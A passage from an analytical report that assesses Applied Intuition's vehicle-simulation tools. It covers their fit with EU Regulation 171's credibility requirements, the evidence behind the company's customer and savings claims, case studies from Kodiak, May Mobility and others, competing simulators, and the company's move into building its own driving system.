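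*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on who does what. This voluntary guidance for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre concerns a different regulation, on fully automated vehicles, but its approach to credibility is very similar. The maker of the simulation software typically checks the code, and the applicant collects the evidence. Whoever builds the toolchain has to check its numerical accuracy, because that depends on choices such as the time step. The table extends this division to the other main checks, based on what a supplier could know without having the car.

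| Check | What the platform's maker can supply | What the carmaker still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Evidence from software tests | The evidence covers the versions and functions in use |
| Numerical accuracy | Documentation and settings | Time steps and rounding do not distort its own results |
| Repeatability and records | Deterministic runs and version tracking | It can trace each result to the exact toolchain that produced it |
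| Vehicle and sensor models | General models, or models of commercial sensors | The models match its own brakes, tires and sensors |
| Agreement with physical tests | Software for comparing the data | Simulated and real runs agree closely enough for the purpose |
| Competent staff | Training | Its teams understand the limits of the simulation |

VIVALDI's four published areas fit the first and third rows best. Some of the unpublished requirements may well concern realism, but TÜV SÜD could not have compared the platform with a car that a customer hasn't built yet.

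For the cut-in, the carmaker would drive the test on a track, reproduce it in simulation and compare the two. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest starting with a replay of the real car's path to compare the sensor data, then comparing what the perception software detects, and finally letting the stack drive. One of their simplest measures compares peak values:

|real peak − simulated peak| / real peak × 100

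Comparing peak deceleration can miss a difference in when the car starts to brake. Suppose braking peaks at 6 m/s² both on the track and in simulation, but the simulated car starts to brake 0.3 seconds sooner. The error in peak deceleration is zero, yet at a closing speed of 13.9 m/s the earlier start gives the simulated car an extra 4 m, a fifth of the available gap. Comparing the whole braking curve will reveal the difference only if the engineer lines up the recordings by an event other than the start of braking, such as the start of the lane change. Lining them up by the moment braking begins, which the guidance's suggested method could do, would remove the delay from the comparison. Regulation 171 sensibly lists the start of braking as a possible separate measure.

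Neither text sets a general threshold for how closely simulated results must match physical ones. The carmaker has to justify a threshold for its purpose, and the match is established only for the conditions it tested. If all the track runs were on dry asphalt at up to 100 km/h, a simulated cut-in at 120 km/h in the rain is an extrapolation. Under Annex 5, the assessor may test the complete toolchain and ask for virtual or physical tests to be repeated if their results disagree.

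"Already credibility-assessed" fairly describes part of the platform, but it is misleading as a description of the toolchain that a carmaker would present for approval. The certificate may well save customers months of arguing about record-keeping and repeatability, as the company suggests, but an assessor cannot use it to determine whether the simulated brakes match the real ones.

The rules are also still changing. The edition of Regulation 171 published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) in September 2025 still includes Annex 5, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists further amendments proposed in 2026. In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for showing that virtual test results are trustworthy, which Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles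 published* describes as the first of its kind. Applied Intuition's VIVALDI announcement, published more than two months earlier, does not mention the standard.

### When AI agents run the tests

Dana, Applied Intuition's agent platform, lets AI agents operate the tools for engineers. An engineer can ask in plain language for a check of the latest stack against cut-ins. The agents can then search the recorded drives, replay them in open loop, rebuild the scenes for closed-loop tests and vary the weather with generative models. They can also train simulated road users to provoke failures. The results go into a shared analysis system, where other agents look for failures and help decide what to do next.

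Applied Intuition says every result remains traceable through the whole process. This would help with Regulation 171, under which a manufacturer should be able to trace each output to its inputs and to the toolchain version that produced it. A complete record lets an auditor reconstruct what the agents did, but it doesn't establish that they chose the right tests or that rain added by a generative model affects a camera the way real rain does.

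AI agents may also change the tool confidence level. In the chain that Slotosch and colleagues analyzed, several tools needed no qualification because people had agreed to check their output. If an agent takes over such a check, the carmaker has to assess how likely the agent is to miss an error, and the level may go back up. Under Annex 5, the manufacturer is expected to document the training and experience of the teams that run the simulations, but the annex does not mention AI agents.

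The company also used Dana on its own products. It says it rebuilt a significant portion of its autonomy tools platform's core functionality in six months, and that its engineers now deploy software five to ten times a day on average, up from once every few weeks. It is unknown whether the TÜV Nord or TÜV SÜD certificate applies to the rebuilt software. TÜV Nord's 2021 assessment cannot have covered code written years later, and Applied Intuition has not said whether TÜV Nord has since extended it. TÜV SÜD's certificate came four weeks after Dana's launch, so it could cover the rebuilt parts, but the announcement mentions neither Dana nor a version number.

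A simulation's credibility depends partly on how closely it matches its earlier version. Ciuffo and colleagues reproduce a NASA scale that runs from 0, for no evidence, to 4, for a simulation nearly identical to its predecessor. A new model or one with major changes scores 1. A carmaker that wants to rely on either certificate should ask which version the inspectors examined and what has changed since.

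## Who uses the tools, and how well supported are the claims made for them?

### Eighteen of which twenty?

Applied Intuition's best-known claim is that 18 of the top 20 carmakers are its customers, the figure given in its overview for 2024. The number has grown since 2021, when the company's *Announcing Our $175M Series D Funding* claimed only "the majority of the top ten". *Applied Intuition*, an entry in the business directory Boring Business Nerd, gives 17 of the top 20 as of July 2023. Reardon's *Applied Intuition* (2024), a profile for the Air & Space Forces Association, repeats the 17 and refers to "our products", so the figure evidently came from the company.

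Nobody outside Applied Intuition seems to have counted the major automakers that use its tools. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a widely read report from a venture capital firm, shows the number rising from zero in 2016 to 18 in 2024, but its only source for these figures is Applied Intuition.

In an article published by the investor a16z in July 2026, Andreessen and colleagues made the narrower claim that by 2025 the company had eighteen of the twenty leading *non-Chinese* carmakers as customers. It is narrower because a global top 20 would include the Chinese carmakers BYD and Geely. Neither version of the claim comes with a list of the twenty. In the small print under the article, a16z says it has not independently verified information from companies it invests in.

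The word "customer" also doesn't specify which products a carmaker buys. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, agreed in October 2025 to take the company's infotainment platform, the software behind the cabin screens (Applied Intuition, 2025). A carmaker can buy that without ever running a driving simulation. Sacra, a market-research firm, describes the 18 as buyers of testing and validation software in *Applied Intuition OEM autonomy platform*. That may be true, but the company's own wording is that they "trust" its "solutions".

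A carmaker that buys the simulators might use them in one team or in fifty, and an announcement can reveal little about how they are used. For example, Applied Intuition (2026) announced in October that Nissan would adopt its vehicle operating system and development tools, extending a relationship that began in 2020. Six years is a long time to keep a supplier, but it doesn't show whether Nissan has ever used a simulation result to decide that a driving system was ready for sale.

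In April 2024, Applied Intuition (2024) announced that it and Audi would build a shared framework for validating automated driving systems, getting them approved and releasing them. The framework was still a plan, and the announcement mentions no system that Audi had released with it.

Demand for the company's products is strong. Asplund (2026), in *Applied Intuition at $830M/year up 2x YoY*, estimates its annual recurring revenue at $830 million in 2025, double the year before, and reports a valuation of $15 billion from June 2025. Those figures cover defense, trucking and infotainment as well as testing tools, and they don't measure whether the products make cars safer.

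### What the customers report

Applied Intuition's customer page, *18 of the top 20 automakers trust our solutions*, links to five case studies. Only two concern large carmaking groups. One is about Toyota and the other is about Scania, a truckmaker in the Volkswagen Group. The remaining three are about self-driving developers.

Toyota's automated-driving unit, then called Woven Planet, wanted to test software for busy highways. According to Applied Intuition's *Using simulation to drive Toyota's automated driving system development process*, the unit tested the whole stack in simulation, including perception, with models of Toyota's own cameras. Its goal was to run tens of thousands of scenarios at once. Three Toyota employees praise the tools by name. Applied Intuition reports a shorter development cycle and high-quality software "without re-work", but gives no figures for either. It writes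 that its software "informs" Woven Planet's development decisions, a weaker claim than saying that Toyota relied on it to release a system.

May Mobility, which operates self-driving shuttles in the United States and Japan, runs Simian tests through Cloud Engine when its code changes and uses Log Sim to check whether a shuttle would have coped if the safety driver had not taken over. According to Applied Intuition's *Transforming urban transportation challenges with simulation*, simulation also replaces the long "soak tests" that shuttles used to drive on real routes before a software update. Of the five cases, this comes closest to a release decision, although a human operator still rode in the shuttles at the time.

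I would be wary of dropping soak tests altogether. They can expose faults that build up over hours and that a thirty-second scenario will miss, such as a program slowly running out of memory. May Mobility may not have dropped them as completely as the case study suggests, since Applied Intuition's *How May Mobility Uses Applied's Simulation Software* (2023) describes only "a portion" of its testing moving into simulation. The accounts also differ on the engineering time saved, which is "hours" in one and "countless" hours in the other.

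The most informative account comes from a customer, the self-driving truck company Kodiak AI. *The virtual road ahead* describes a car that suddenly pulled over from the middle lane of a Texas highway and stopped on the shoulder. Kodiak's truck moved over to give it room, but late, because its perception software made poor use of long-distance measurements. Engineers improved the software and re-simulated the drive, and the truck noticed the car sooner and changed lanes earlier. They then ran the new code against their other scenarios to check that nothing else had become significantly worse. Finally, they added a simulated vehicle in the center lane, and the truck stayed in its lane and slowed down.

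This is good evidence that the tools help engineers find and fix faults. It is weaker evidence about overall safety, because Kodiak gives no pass rates and does not say how closely the simulated truck matched the real one. Kodiak does say it checks the simulator by making sure the software behaves the same way in simulation as on the road, but it concedes that simulated sensor data does "not perfectly represent the real world".

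Applied Intuition's "5x" coverage claim is based on RideFlux, a South Korean robotaxi developer. RideFlux's own simulator could not produce enough scenarios as the company added vehicles and expanded its operational design domain (ODD). Applied Intuition says that after RideFlux switched to Simian and Log Sim, its scenario library grew more than threefold and its coverage more than fivefold.

The case study doesn't define coverage or give a baseline. If coverage is a percentage, a rise of more than fivefold means that RideFlux started below 20%. The ODD was also growing, so the total number of situations to cover may have changed. The multiple also depends on how finely the team divides its ODD. Full coverage would mean that RideFlux had tested every situation, but its cars could still have handled some of them badly.

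A partnership manager at Scania gives a higher estimate in *Startup collaboration within Combient Foundry* (2025), saying that the company can develop the verification of self-driving software "ten to a hundred times faster" and keep physical tests for the late stages. A range that wide is an expectation rather than a measurement. Scania is also not a neutral source, because two months earlier its parent, TRATON, had chosen Applied Intuition's vehicle software for all its truck brands (Applied Intuition, 2025).

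Some documented uses are for research rather than for releasing a vehicle. The research institute of the Korean National Police University turned parts of the country's Road Traffic Act into Simian scenarios and used Validation Toolset to track whether a driving stack obeyed the law. Applied Intuition's *How the Korean Police Science Institute uses Simian and Basis* (2023) describes this as a study of whether such testing is feasible. A researcher at the institute calls the products' performance "exceptional", but the article reports no test results.

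Other users run simulations before physical tests. Torc, a self-driving truck subsidiary of Daimler Truck, began using the simulator in early 2020, when the pandemic stopped its road tests. It was still using the simulator to check new features before they went on the road when Applied Intuition (2021) announced a longer partnership. The Japanese parts maker AISIN uses simulated sensors and traffic for what Applied Intuition calls "pre-verification" of automated parking, but had not finished deploying the tools.

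There is no clear public example of a customer's safety report citing a result from these tools as evidence. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, lists reports from Kodiak, May Mobility, Torc, GM and Volkswagen in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index, though listing a report does not mean endorsing it. The closest example is a related post. Kodiak AI's *Safety, first and always* says Kodiak developed its simulation platform with Applied Intuition, but it presents the platform as a way to develop the truck and cites no result from it as proof of safety. More recently, Smith has described a probabilistic risk assessment as one of the main tools behind Kodiak's evidence for safety.

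Developers sometimes name a simulator in these reports. Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) describes Waabi World, a simulator the self-driving truck company built itself. A company has more reason to advertise its own simulator than a supplier's, so the lack of any mention of Applied Intuition is only weak evidence that customers leave out results from its tools.

### Why some developers buy and others build

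Applied Intuition won its first big contract with a traditional carmaker from General Motors. According to Andreessen and colleagues, GM invited bids for development tools around 2018 or 2019 and received 28, including bids from NVIDIA and the engineering-software company Ansys. They say Applied Intuition won because its products performed better against GM's specification. If the account is right, GM's engineers compared the products almost directly and had good reason to choose carefully. But the account comes from an investor in Applied Intuition and omits the specification and the scores, and the tender took place years before Neural Sim existed.

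Cruise, a self-driving company that GM owned at the time, turned Applied Intuition down. The investors explain that large robotaxi developers planned to build their own tools and saw no need to wait for a start-up, so Applied Intuition sold first to smaller teams such as Voyage. They also point out that GM later closed Cruise after a safety incident, while Applied Intuition thrived, but they don't connect the incident to Cruise's simulator, so the comparison doesn't support the case for Applied Intuition's tools.

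Kodiak bought its simulator to avoid spending millions on building one, and RideFlux found that it needed fewer people once it stopped maintaining its own tools. A developer that builds its own simulator can fit it closely to its sensors and software and change it without waiting for a supplier.

Gatik, which develops self-driving delivery trucks, chose to build its own simulator, Arena, which it introduced in 2025. FleetOwner's *Gatik unveils simulation platform to accelerate commercialization of autonomous trucking solution* describes how Arena edits recorded drives, adds simulated road users and generates data for several sensors. Chief executive Gautam Narang said Arena gives the company "the control, realism, and flexibility" it needs. Gatik was also working with NVIDIA to add the chipmaker's Cosmos models, which generate realistic driving scenes.

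Carmakers that prefer to buy their tools can also choose from established competitors, which Sacra's *Applied Intuition Unifies Vehicle Validation* lists as dSPACE, Siemens, Ansys, IPG Automotive and Vector. Some of them built their businesses around test benches, where engineers connect a car's real computer to a simulated road. Sacra's *Cloud Native Simulation Accelerates Releases* argues that this history makes dSPACE and IPG slower to release cloud-based tools for self-driving software, although both now offer some. For a team testing the final hardware, a supplier's long experience with benches may matter more than a fast cloud service.

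NVIDIA gives away much of its software. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* presents AlpaSim, an open-source simulator that runs a driving stack in closed loop through streets rebuilt with Gaussian splatting, the technique Neural Sim also uses. Anyone can read AlpaSim's code and repeat a published test, which is an advantage over a commercial product. But NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for testing autonomous vehicle behavior* calls it a "research simulator", so a carmaker may have more work before using it in a safety case. NVIDIA is also a partner of Applied Intuition, whose *Advancing Autonomy* offers tools that use Cosmos to add to and generate data.

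No independent comparison of Applied Intuition's suite with these alternatives seems to exist. A buyer would have to test the candidates on its own problems, as GM reportedly did.

### The 90% claim

When Applied Intuition and Luminar announced their lidar models in April 2024, they said carmakers could save millions of dollars a year by "shifting 90% of real-world perception development and testing into simulation", according to AutoTechInsight's *Applied Intuition and Luminar team up to accelerate ADAS and AD development*.

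The announcement does not report that any carmaker has done this, or say what the 90% is a share of. It could be test cases, miles, engineers' hours or money, and these can give very different results. Suppose a team has 1,000 perception tests, of which 900 take an hour each on the road and 100 take ten hours each. Moving the 900 short tests into simulation would move 90% of the tests but only 47% of the road time (900 of 1,900 hours).

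The figure also does not measure whether the simulated tests give correct results. A team could move 90% of its testing to simulation by cancelling most of its drives, and its perception software might get worse. Supporting the claim would require showing that the team still finds the faults that the cancelled road tests would have found. No one independent appears to have tested this, and the announcement gives no method that others could repeat.

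Automotive Technology's *Applied Intuition Launches Automated Parking Development Solution for ADAS and AD* carries further company claims that customers can develop parking systems "up to 12x faster", cut cloud simulation costs by up to 70% and improve perception in targeted cases by up to three times. These are best-case figures, and a typical customer could gain far less. I find it easy to believe that simulation saves a lot of time and money, and Kodiak's example shows how it might, but there is little evidence for these particular figures.

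### Testing its own driver

Applied Intuition now also makes the kind of software its tools test. In August 2025 it launched a self-driving system for passenger cars, which AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2025) describes as a path from advanced driver assistance to full self-driving under set conditions. In March 2026 Applied Intuition and LG Innotek announced that they were adapting the system to LG Innotek's sensors and using simulation as part of the validation.

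The company evaluates this system with Neural Sim. Applied Intuition says that the company's engineers have rebuilt thousands of recorded events and run thousands of simulations a day, and that they find bugs months earlier than they would through road tests.

There is a good case that using Neural Sim in-house makes it better. If it draws a parked van badly and the simulated car brakes for no reason, the company's engineers lose time and can complain directly to the tool's developers. They also have the real car, so they can drive the same street and compare. An outside customer might keep such a comparison secret or never make it.

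But heavy use does not show that the results are accurate. The company has not published its driving system's test scores or the number of simulated failures its engineers confirmed on the road. It also has a commercial interest in the simulator appearing accurate, since a large gap between simulation and reality would reflect badly on both the simulator and the driving system. Its engineers will naturally first fix the simulation errors that affect their own driving system. Other errors may affect a customer's system, which has different cameras and differently trained perception.

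Carmakers that buy the driving system may be able to check more than the public can. The company sells the system as a "white box" and promises these buyers full transparency. They could also run their own track tests and compare the results with Neural Sim's predictions. Customers that buy only the tools don't get this access to the company's internal results, and the public has to rely on the company's own account of them.

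The new business also makes Applied Intuition a competitor of some of its customers. A carmaker developing its own driving system may hesitate to put its recorded drives and failed tests into a rival's software, because together they show where its system is weakest. Contracts can restrict what the supplier sees, and the carmaker can run Neural Sim on its own computers instead of in the cloud.
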